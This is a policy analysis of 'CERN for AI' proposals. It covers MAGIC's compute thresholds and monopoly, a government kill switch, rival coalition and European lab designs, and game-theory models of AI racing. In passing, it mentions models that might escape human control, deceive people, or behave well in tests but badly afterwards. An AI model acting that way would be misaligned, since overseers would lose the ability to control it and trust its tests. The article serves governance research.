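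In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil move the two compute limits into the main text and rename them. The higher limit becomes the moratorium threshold, initially set at 10^24 FLOP, and only MAGIC may train models above it. The lower limit becomes the danger threshold, below which MAGIC would leave developers alone.

The larger change affects companies between the two. Under the July scheme they had to let inspectors watch. Under *Taking control* they would have to supply affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. National regulators certified by MAGIC would judge the evidence, and MAGIC would set the acceptable level of risk. If the evidence were inconclusive, the company could not go ahead.

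Miotti and Wasil give some examples of such evidence. A company might show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that it knows every fact the model has learned, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They admit that these are only illustrations and that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense.

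The consortium's proponents hope to borrow from nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals say that a reactor should raise nearby residents' cancer risk by no more than 0.1%. Engineers can estimate this risk because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail and can work out which combinations of failures would release radiation. Nobody has comparable failure records for neural networks.

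Until someone finds a way to produce the evidence, an honest regulator would have to reject every applicant. No company could then train models between the two limits, so the danger threshold would be the real cap on industry. Miotti and Wasil give no figure for that threshold, so it is unclear how much of the AI industry their plan would close. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would affect far fewer developers than one of 10^21.

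Their reasons for choosing 10^24 as the higher limit are also loose. They cite a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s, and GPT-4's exam results, including a score at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. They also cite predictions such as that of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. These are reasons to set some limit soon, but they don't explain why it should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25.

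In its later notes, MIRI is franker about the same number. It concedes that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so any figure is a gamble, and it recommends choosing one well below the current frontier. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The comparison assumes that the cliff exists, which many AI researchers do not accept.

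Another objection is that compute should not determine the final decision at all. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Regulators would then evaluate those models and use the results to help decide what restrictions to impose. The danger threshold works somewhat like this, since crossing it triggers a review, but no evaluation, however favourable, would let a company cross the moratorium threshold. Defenders of the cap can reply that testing a finished model may come too late.

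### Which models could a company still train?

The table applies the rules to specific models, the last two of which are invented. The danger threshold is unspecified, so for illustration the table uses 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft requires developers to declare their training runs and get approval.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10^24 cap | Who could train it |
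|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 times the cap | Only MAGIC |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 times the cap | Only MAGIC |
| A mid-sized chatbot | 3 × 10^23 | just under a third | A company that satisfies its regulator |
| A program that reads chest X-rays | 10^19 | one hundred-thousandth | Anyone |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, seven months before either paper, so the cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed would have held companies below a level that OpenAI had already passed. OpenAI could not have trained a replacement for GPT-4, its leading product, but it could apparently have kept selling the model, since both papers restrict training and neither calls for withdrawing existing models except in an emergency. MAGIC, which was to start its research at about the level of the cap, would have had to obtain a company's model or train one itself.

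The MAGIC plan's cap of 10^24 FLOP is much stricter than existing law. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 falls below that threshold, so its compute alone would not trigger those requirements, but under the MAGIC plan a company could not train it at all. GPT-4 is above both thresholds, and in Europe its developer has to meet the extra requirements. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. All of these would exceed the MAGIC cap, as would any model trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

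The cap would not block the X-ray program, because training it takes little compute. But the cap would apply to narrow and general systems alike, although Hausenloy and colleagues promise that narrow systems would remain unaffected. If a company needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train software for driverless cars, the cap would stop it. Miotti and Wasil rely on the vast majority of AI development needing far less compute. The MIRI draft addresses the problem by allowing exemptions for specialised applications.

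The wording of a cap can determine whether it covers further training of an existing model. Suppose that a company downloads DeepSeek-R1 and trains it for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training runs above the cap, so this run would be legal because it is only half that size. Miotti and Wasil would limit the total computing power used to train a system, so the same run would be illegal because the finished system has taken about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, which the company would exceed.

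### The timetable and the kill switch

Miotti and Wasil hoped that one major country, such as the United States or Britain, would immediately cap training compute and then draft a treaty (their own draft appeared in November 2023). Governments would meet to consider the treaty six months after the British summit, and most major AI powers would sign within twelve months. MAGIC would give members technical help, while states that refused to join could face sanctions as well as the export controls. *Taking control* was revised in September 2025, with changes to the authorship and some references. The revision kept the thresholds and this timetable, although the dates had already passed without a treaty.

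In the meantime, the same country would build what Miotti and Wasil call a "kill switch", which would be mostly an administrative system. Developers would register large training runs in a government database. A small team of officials would watch for signs of danger, such as a model that could help develop biological weapons or escape human control, and would have a direct line to the people running each project. In an emergency, they would order the developer or its cloud provider to stop the run or cut off access to a model already in use. MAGIC would later maintain a similar system for the world's leaders.

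They also want the government to practise every few months. In one drill, officials would pretend that a new way of prompting ChatGPT let users carry out very dangerous cyberattacks, and would work with OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes. This is sensible, since an untested emergency procedure may well fail. But ChatGPT is relatively easy to shut down, because it runs on computers that OpenAI controls or rents, and officials could reach the people in charge with one phone call. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 sit on private machines in many countries, and nobody has a list of them. The switch could not withdraw those copies, though it could prevent the next model of that size if officials found out about it in time.

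### The lab as judge of its own monopoly

MAGIC would also decide where the moratorium threshold lies and when to move it. Miotti and Wasil see that it could go wrong in two ways. If the threshold is too high, someone could legally build AGI outside the lab. If it is too low, harmless work has to stop. (Their text has the two the wrong way round, and the 2025 revision repeats the slip.)

This gives the lab a conflict of interest, because the threshold also determines which systems only it may train. If MAGIC cut the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, companies could no longer train the mid-sized chatbot in the table, but MAGIC could. Member states would profit from the cut if they were by then earning money from the lab's systems. Governments whose companies were training just below the limit could instead press MAGIC to raise it.

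Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether MAGIC was lowering the threshold out of prudence or self-interest. Improvements in methods would sometimes justify lowering it, but only MAGIC would have trained models above the threshold, and its compartmentalization would keep the evidence from outsiders. Companies would also depend on MAGIC for permission to work below the threshold. It would certify the regulators who judged them and set the level of risk they had to meet, and Miotti and Wasil suggest that it might also develop the safety tests.

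Under the plan, signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss the threshold, but MAGIC would make the final decision. Before the lab built more powerful systems, both world leaders and its own researchers would need compelling evidence that it could do so safely. This check applies only to what the lab builds, not to what it forbids others to build.

Conjecture's July version avoided the problem by having the British taskforce set both thresholds. The taskforce was not meant to train frontier models, so it had no monopoly to protect. The joint lab was a separate and more distant goal. By October, the proposal had combined the regulator and the lab into one organisation.

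The United States, by contrast, separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission used to do both, and critics complained that it was too close to the industry. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose risk limits Miotti and Wasil hold up as a model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts, also found support for sharing responsibility. Participants generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set such thresholds, although the question was about AI regulation in general, not a lab with a monopoly.

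Member states could follow Congress's example and put a separate agency in charge of the threshold. The agency would have no products to protect, but it would need to know what models above the threshold can do, and only the lab could tell it. Its inspectors would therefore need access to every compartment and the right to see unpublished results, and would be among the few people who knew all of the lab's secrets.

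## How do other plans called "CERN for AI" differ?

Unlike MAGIC, most plans called "CERN for AI" would not restrict what other developers train. In EU policy debates, the phrase usually refers to public funding for European research. The plans differ on whether the lab would train frontier models and whether anyone else would be forbidden to.

According to a comment on *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". The commenter, who says they wrote the reply with Anthropic's AI model Claude, reports that the institute found four uses of the phrase: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs, an international institute that tests other people's models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint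 project to build frontier models.

Only the joint project has to train frontier models, and none of the four requires a ban. The reply supports a version in which the leading companies pause and merge, but reports that almost nobody argues for it openly. The proposals were already vague in 2023, when Wright's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a student project for a course on AI governance, found it unclear whether they were meant to make AI safer or more capable.

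### An inspectorate beside the lab

MAGIC would set the compute limit that protects its own monopoly. University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield would divide the work between two bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a summary of a $15,000 research grant. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries use their computing power, and a CERN for AI would bring frontier training runs together in one facility. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to certain safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute, and restrictions on chip imports would enforce this rule.

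Each body would make the other's work easier:

- The agency would protect the lab from competitors. A government that broke its commitment and started its own frontier project would put its supply of new chips at risk.
- The lab would simplify inspection. If countries have agreed to do all frontier training in one place, inspectors who find a very large run anywhere else don't need to judge whether it is safe.
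- The lab would give countries a reason to sign, because it would share its models with them under the agency's supervision.

The grant summary's only example of how the two bodies reinforce each other is the supervised sharing of models. The other links are inferences from the design.

The nuclear trade offers a rough precedent. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, has refused major sales to states without recognised nuclear weapons unless they let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities. In 2008 it waived the condition for India. Suppliers of AI chips would also be tempted to make exceptions for large customers and allies.

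A chip rule would also be weakest against the countries that matter most. It can restrict future chips but not those already in data centres, and China is building its own supply chain. It is hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands cutting off the United States, where most of the leading developers are, so the United States would have to choose to restrict its own developers.

Belfield's design is closer to MAGIC than to the European plans, because centralising frontier training rules out rival frontier labs. But countries that sign could still own large numbers of chips, presumably to run the shared models and train smaller ones. Someone would have to decide what counts as frontier training. The agency could do that, which would avoid MAGIC's conflict of interest.

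### A merger of the leading developers

Hogarth and the MAGIC proposal say little about how existing companies would give up their frontier work. Miles Brundage devotes much of *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a post he wrote after leaving OpenAI, to that problem. He imagines a small coalition of companies and countries growing into the world's leading AI project. The project would be civilian, might occupy several sites, and would proceed in four overlapping steps.

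1. Members design and build highly secure chips and data centres. Today's AI data centres, as Brundage sees them, are either big and insecure or secure and small. He wants to reach the highest of five levels of protection for model weights defined by RAND, an American research institute.
2. They pool their safety research. Each company lets experts from its competitors attack its models to find flaws, and together they agree on rules for building more capable systems. The public has a say in how much risk to accept, such as whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is a fair price for the next level of capability.
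3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human level.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, through remote access to the best systems and wider access to weaker copies. They might publish the weights of some models.

Brundage would secure the project before pooling everyone's best methods, because poor security would make the combined methods easy to steal. He also suggests dividing up the knowledge inside the project so that one defector could not take all of it to a rival. He favors less secrecy than the MAGIC planners, though, because he thinks hiding the whole project would deprive it of outside criticism and make other countries suspect an attempt to race ahead.

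The first two steps don't stop companies from making their models more capable. Brundage expects the third to speed up progress, because each company has much less than half of the relevant computing power and their secrets only partly overlap. A project founded out of caution could therefore advance AI faster than its members did separately. He calls the third step the most dangerous if members do it carelessly, but suspects that even a fairly reckless version would be safer than the present course.

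#### What would draw members in

Companies might join because they fear that governments would otherwise come to see the industry as reckless and nationalise it or regulate it out of existence. Chip makers and construction firms could expect large orders. Brundage also mentions prestige, and the possibility that some executives would think joining was right.

Governments could spend less on competing in military AI and would have a say in how the project was run. Poorer countries could get access to advanced systems they might otherwise lack, provided the project seriously committed to sharing them. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start, with early help from its close intelligence allies and from countries that make chips or chip-making machines, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the project cannot put off the question of China for long, and he hopes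 every country will eventually join.

Companies could commit resources gradually. One might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Members could also sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed. Both methods reduce the risk of going first, but they do little for the leading company, which would trade its secrets for less valuable ones. Competition law is another obstacle. Brundage, who notes that he is not a lawyer, suspects that companies would need special permission from governments to cooperate this closely.

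#### Whether outsiders would be breaking the law

Brundage's lab would train frontier models, but his plan does not require a ban on rivals. He writes that competing with the project "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the coalition has got. In the project's early years, there might be no international law against competing with it, and members would monitor outsiders through surveillance and espionage, much as they do already. Smaller models and data centres would fall outside the project's scope.

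He is also unsure what to do about military AI. He defines the project as civilian, unlike the "Manhattan Project for AI" that some Americans were discussing at the time, but he considers letting it do defensive military work. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) also compares an international lab with a national project on the Manhattan model. It uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a model for the lab's operating rules.

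### A European lab with no ban

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to have a lab that could one day compete with the leading American companies. Its first report on the idea, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, is subtitled "The EU's seat at the table". The centre's *Building CERN for AI* followed in early 2025 with a plan for the institution.

The lab would aim to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. It would study how to interpret models and make them reliable, scale up the most promising approaches, develop applications for social problems and work on hardware. The centre says the lab must eventually be able to advance the world's most capable AI systems, and must strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start.

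Part of the lab would work like ARPA, the American agency that funded the precursor of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund teams in universities and companies. Other teams would work in-house, where managers could protect sensitive research and combine results quickly. The centre wants safeguards against industrial espionage and theft of model weights, and wants them tightened as the systems become more capable.

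The first members would be countries in the European Union and European Economic Area, plus trusted partners in the EU's research programme such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later through tiers of membership that keep sensitive technology within a smaller group. Members' representatives would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the lab's mission and the other on scaling and deployment.

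The centre recommends setting up the lab as a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that the EU can already create under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. EuroHPC, which manages the EU's shared supercomputers, is one. Creating another would not require a new treaty, as CERN did, and companies could be partners in it. The law creating the lab could regulate it but would be an odd way to ban anyone else's research, and the centre doesn't propose such a ban.

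The lab would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years. The Parliament Magazine's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* puts this at a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide the core funding, supplemented by licence fees, rental of computing power and industry money for particular programmes.

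€30 billion is a lot of money for European science but not for the AI industry, where Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. In its blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations finds hope in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done well with relatively few resources. But *RAISE the bar*, a submission by the centre on EU research policy, points out that DeepSeek's efficiency still depended on infrastructure worth billions of dollars, and argues from this for concentrating money and researchers in one place. That dependence is also a reason to doubt that €30 billion would be enough for long.

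### What the European Commission has done

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since likened two initiatives, the AI gigafactories and AI for Science, to a CERN for AI, according to Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories.

Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported that the Commission invited bids in July 2026 to build the gigafactories, which are large data centres. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* sets out the terms. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each of four sites and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, or up to €5 billion in all, and member states would match that amount. The Commission expects to choose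 the winners by early 2027. Companies, universities and public authorities would use the machines to train and run their own models. They would not have to share a research programme, and the total public funding is about a third of what the Centre for Future Generations wants for one lab.

Hoos and Irgens describe AI for Science as largely a bundle of research grants. A related scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, asks companies and foundations to donate models, data and computing power to researchers. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Mistral among the first to make pledges. It also reports that Mistral and CERN itself plan to develop what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics.

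The Commission has also supported a large model without founding a lab. In June 2026 it chose a consortium led by Domyn, an Italian company, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (weights) that works in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (Key4biz, *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”*).

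#### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, the Élysée announced a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are launching it with the European Commission. Telecompaper expects it to start work in the second quarter of 2027 (*EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

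Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit lab whose shareholder is a consortium of the participating states, which more states can join. The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, not all of it in cash. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The lab intends to study more than chatbots, for instance models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action. Its founders speak of open science but have not decided the terms on which it will publish its models.

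The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-chip time a year for five years. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one year's contribution would be about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train nine models the size of GPT-4. MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent EFAI from using more than about 0.6% of that on any single model. The chips might be slower than assumed, and Libnanews cautions that the offer's value depends on whether enough of them can work together. Even so, the cap would forbid much of what European governments are preparing to pay for.

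#### Too small, or the wrong idea

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They attribute CERN's success to six features: a treaty between governments, independence from companies and from any single state or body, a council with both scientists and politicians from each country, stable long-term funding, a concentrated site, and researchers who come for a while and then take home what they have learned. They don't list a monopoly. Gigafactories and research grants have few of the six features. EFAI is a laboratory, but it would also fall short because it relies on private partners and its announced commitments last five years. Hoos and Irgens speak for laboratories that would benefit from a new institution, but their description of CERN is fair.

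The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on AI in science and academia. It calls for Europe to build world-leading models and promises a market worth trillions of euros. By contrast, Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) quotes Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, as saying that a CERN for AI should help citizens benefit from the technology rather than race to train ever-bigger models in the name of "sovereignty".

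The politicians sound more like the centre than like Jones. At the Paris meeting where governments launched EFAI, Emmanuel Macron said "we want to win this race" about a wider industrial effort by eight European companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Hogarth, by contrast, used the CERN comparison because he wanted the race to slow down.

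### Racing when rivals stay legal

A joint lab can end racing among its members. Companies that have merged their frontier work no longer need to release models early to beat one another, and their security engineers can all protect one shared system. Whether this slows the race as a whole depends on who stays out and how close behind they are.

Brundage's plan relies on the joint project having a large lead. With a large enough lead, the project can pause to solve a safety problem without being overtaken, and a small rival won't catch up even if it ignores safety. He admits that how long the project can pause depends on how many competent developers remain outside it, which its members may not know.

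As a rough calculation, suppose the project has ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival, and then stops. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, and the rival discovers or steals the improvements, it will catch up in about two years without buying another chip. If it also doubles its computing power every year, it will catch up in about 15 months. That time would be useful, but many safety problems could take longer to solve. A project that expected to need ten years would have to bring the rival into the project or stop it by law.

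Brundage replies to this sort of worry that the size of the project's lead may matter more than the date when a rival reaches a given ability. If the project's systems are always much better than the rival's, they may be able to defend against whatever the rival builds. He concedes that this fails if some abilities are dangerous in themselves, and suspects that the ability to create new biological weapons is one. In that case a lead only gives everyone else time to prepare defences, whereas a compute cap is meant to keep the rival from getting the ability.

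A lab that starts behind, like the one the Centre for Future Generations wants, has no lead that would give it time to pause. If it paused, the American and Chinese companies would carry on as before. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that such a lab would stay two or three generations behind unless there were also a wider pause. The lab could still do good by inventing safety methods and giving them away. Companies would have strong reason to adopt methods with a low safety tax (the money, time or performance lost by making a system safer), but much less reason to adopt those with a high one.

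### The plans compared

The two plans with budgets would leave competitors alone, and the plans that would shut competitors out contain little about funding. This is probably because the centre and the founders of EFAI had particular funders in mind, while Hogarth, Belfield and the MAGIC planners were writing about a world government effort that did not exist.

| Plan | Exclusivity | Members | Funding | Security | Release of results |
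|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Island | Illegal to try to build "God-like AI" elsewhere | Not specified | Not specified | Sealed site with no outside network | Only systems proved safe |
| MAGIC | Illegal to train above the moratorium threshold elsewhere | United States and China as hoped-for sponsors; open to all states | No budget | Air gap, guards, vetted staff in separate compartments | Findings and products vetted first; benefits shared among members |
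| Belfield's two bodies | Frontier training in one facility; large compute only for countries that sign | Countries that accept verification | Not specified | Agency monitors compute | Models shared under the agency's supervision |
| Brundage's coalition | A ban on rivals is possible but not required | Companies and countries, led by the United States; eventually all countries | Pooled resources of members | Highest RAND level for model weights | Remote access and weaker copies; perhaps published weights |
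| Centre for Future Generations' lab | None | EU and EEA countries and trusted partners, in tiers | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | Sensitive work in-house; protection scaled to capability | Work with universities and industry; licensed technology |
| EFAI | None | Seven EU states; open to others | Over €1 billion in cash and kind, largely private | Not announced | Open science intended; terms undecided |

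## If frontier training is too dangerous for companies, why allow it in one lab?

The MAGIC plan would bar companies from training large models because such models might escape human control, yet let an international laboratory train even larger ones. This exemption makes sense only if the same training run would be safer in the lab than in a company. Supporters argue it would be, mainly because the lab would have no competitors.

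### How racing reduces safety

A decade before MAGIC, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would choose. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the outcome depends on four quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, its skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If μ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.
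- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

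Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team (the difference between s and s(1 − e)), so it gains εse/μ. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, so on average it comes to ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

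s = μ/(en)

or at total safety if μ/(en) is more than 1.

Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter, but it gains just as much from cutting corners. More enmity between teams makes winning more valuable. Both changes lead teams to choose less safety.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know more about their own capability or everyone's. When μ is 1, they give these chances of disaster:

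| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams can make disaster less likely, but only where skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks with safety, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. When μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is 6 and enmity between teams is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

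The race can also leave the teams worse off. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each of the two teams in the 50% case can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen total safety. But if only one team switched to total safety, it would win one race in eight and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and MAGIC takes that advice to its limit by allowing only one lab to do frontier training.

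More recent work mostly agrees about the effect of competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

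There is less evidence about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis that was not planned in advance. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show what a developer without one would do.

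### A team with no rivals

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a lone team, but in their model such a team would have nobody to beat and would gain nothing by cutting corners. It would therefore choose total safety, and the chance of disaster would be zero.

This defence of MAGIC assumes that any team can work with complete safety if it is willing to go slowly. People who oppose the exemption reject that assumption because they think nobody knows how to build a frontier system safely at any speed.

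The model's result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the best known precautions give a safety level of only 0.7. A lone lab would use them and face a 30% chance of disaster, compared with 50% for the two racing teams. The monopoly reduces the risk, though few people would accept what remains. If the best available level is instead 0.4, the two rivals would also take every available precaution, since they would have chosen 0.5 if they could, and the chance of disaster would be 60% with either one lab or two.

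In the harder case, a monopoly can help only by giving researchers time to find better precautions. Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) models this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. He assumes that more capable systems are more dangerous, but that safety research produces knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. With the values he chooses, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later danger by almost two thirds.

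In Gan's model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. If all the labs were required to move at the pace that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. A lone lab would choose that same pace. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted other parts of the model to them.

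Going slowly has no benefit if safety research yields no useful knowledge. A slower lab then only spends longer with a dangerous system, and neither racing labs nor coordinated ones would slow down. The benefit also depends on how long governments will wait. If they allowed a delay of at most 12 months, the best common pace in Gan's model would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Member states that had joined MAGIC for new medicines and a share of its income might find it hard to wait much longer than that.

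A pause can also come too late to be safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the firms stay below the threshold. If the threshold rises a quarter as fast as a firm advances at full speed, a firm that races for a year after reaching it must then stop for three years before the threshold catches up, and the danger continues throughout. An international lab that inherited the companies' best models might start out above the threshold. It would then need to restrict the use of those models as well as stop training new ones.

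### Where could the threshold go?

Opponents of the exemption can argue that no training threshold justifies it. If governments set the threshold low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, states will want to cross it for their own critical projects, such as defence or medical research. If they set it so high that nobody can be sure that crossing it is safe, it isn't safe for the lab either, because losing control of an AI has the same consequences whether a company or an international organisation built it.

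Opponents of the exception can add that a total ban is easier to defend in public. People may accept that nobody should build something because it could kill everyone, but they are less likely to accept that a chosen group can build it safely, especially a group they don't belong to.

MAGIC's proposed threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute to train, and the public used it for years without a catastrophe. MAGIC could therefore train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP without much fear of one. But a government that wanted a model of that size to help run its electricity grid could make the same argument for training one itself.

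MAGIC's supporters can reply that the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is a safety margin, which allows for mistakes about where the danger begins, better training methods and cheating. One inspected lab working inside the margin uses up little of it. If thirty governments work inside it, the chance that one will go too far or that someone will steal its methods is much greater. This argument is reasonable and doesn't require anyone to prove a system safe in advance, but it holds only up to the size and capability of models that people have already used without disaster. Beyond that, the lab needs another reason to think it can succeed where a company would fail.

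The risk of a training run is a matter of degree and depends partly on who carries it out. A team that has studied its previous model for two years may face less risk than one that has studied it for two months. The lab may therefore be safer than a company without being safe, and governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### What a careful lab could do

MAGIC's plan to expand its models slowly helps if danger grows gradually and the researchers can recognise the warning signs. It helps less if a little more training can produce a sudden jump in ability, or if a model behaves well in tests but badly afterwards.

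Small steps may also add up to the same danger as one large one. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates with time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. On that view, taking small steps reduces the training danger only if the lab learns something along the way. So this defence needs tests that researchers can rely on, though it doesn't need advance proof of safety.

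Hausenloy and colleagues say the lab must stop unless it can prove that training is safe. That proof would have to come before the training run. Otherwise the lab would have to train the system to find out whether it should have, and by then it might be too late.

If researchers learn to prove that a system is safe, the lab can continue safely. But a company could then use the same method on its own system, which weakens the case for a monopoly. If no such proof is possible, an honest lab never moves beyond existing capabilities, and the moratorium becomes a complete halt in practice. The exemption is most useful if proof is possible but hard to find, and researchers would find it sooner by training large models.

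The lab could also lower its standards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a project run by the United States government, recommends continually checking whether the project is on course to solve the control problem and keeping the option to turn away from rapid development. That is sound advice for an international lab too, but it would be hard to follow because managers with a large budget and a staff recruited to build advanced AI might have to report that nobody should build it.

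Having no rivals helps even without advance proof of safety, as long as extra time leads to better safety. But the lab's time would be limited. A participant in the online discussion *My rough ranking of different ways superintelligence could be developed* points out that an international coalition would still be racing "the clock", because a rogue developer might eventually build superintelligence in a way nobody could prevent. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, a secret project using 10^24 FLOP could match a model of GPT-4's size in under three years. Matching a more capable system would take longer, but the lab couldn't safely assume it had thirty years.

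Supporters can also argue that the lab would learn things that researchers could not learn under a complete halt. Some failures may appear only in models more capable than any that exist, so researchers who never train such a model may never see them. This argument is strongest if nobody can prove safety in advance, because researchers would then have to rely more on experiments. But the experiments would also be most dangerous in that case.

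Researchers could learn a lot before anyone takes the risk of training new frontier models. Companies have already trained many models above the proposed threshold, and researchers could study those for years during a complete halt. The lab's only advantage over a halt is what researchers could learn from new, stronger models.

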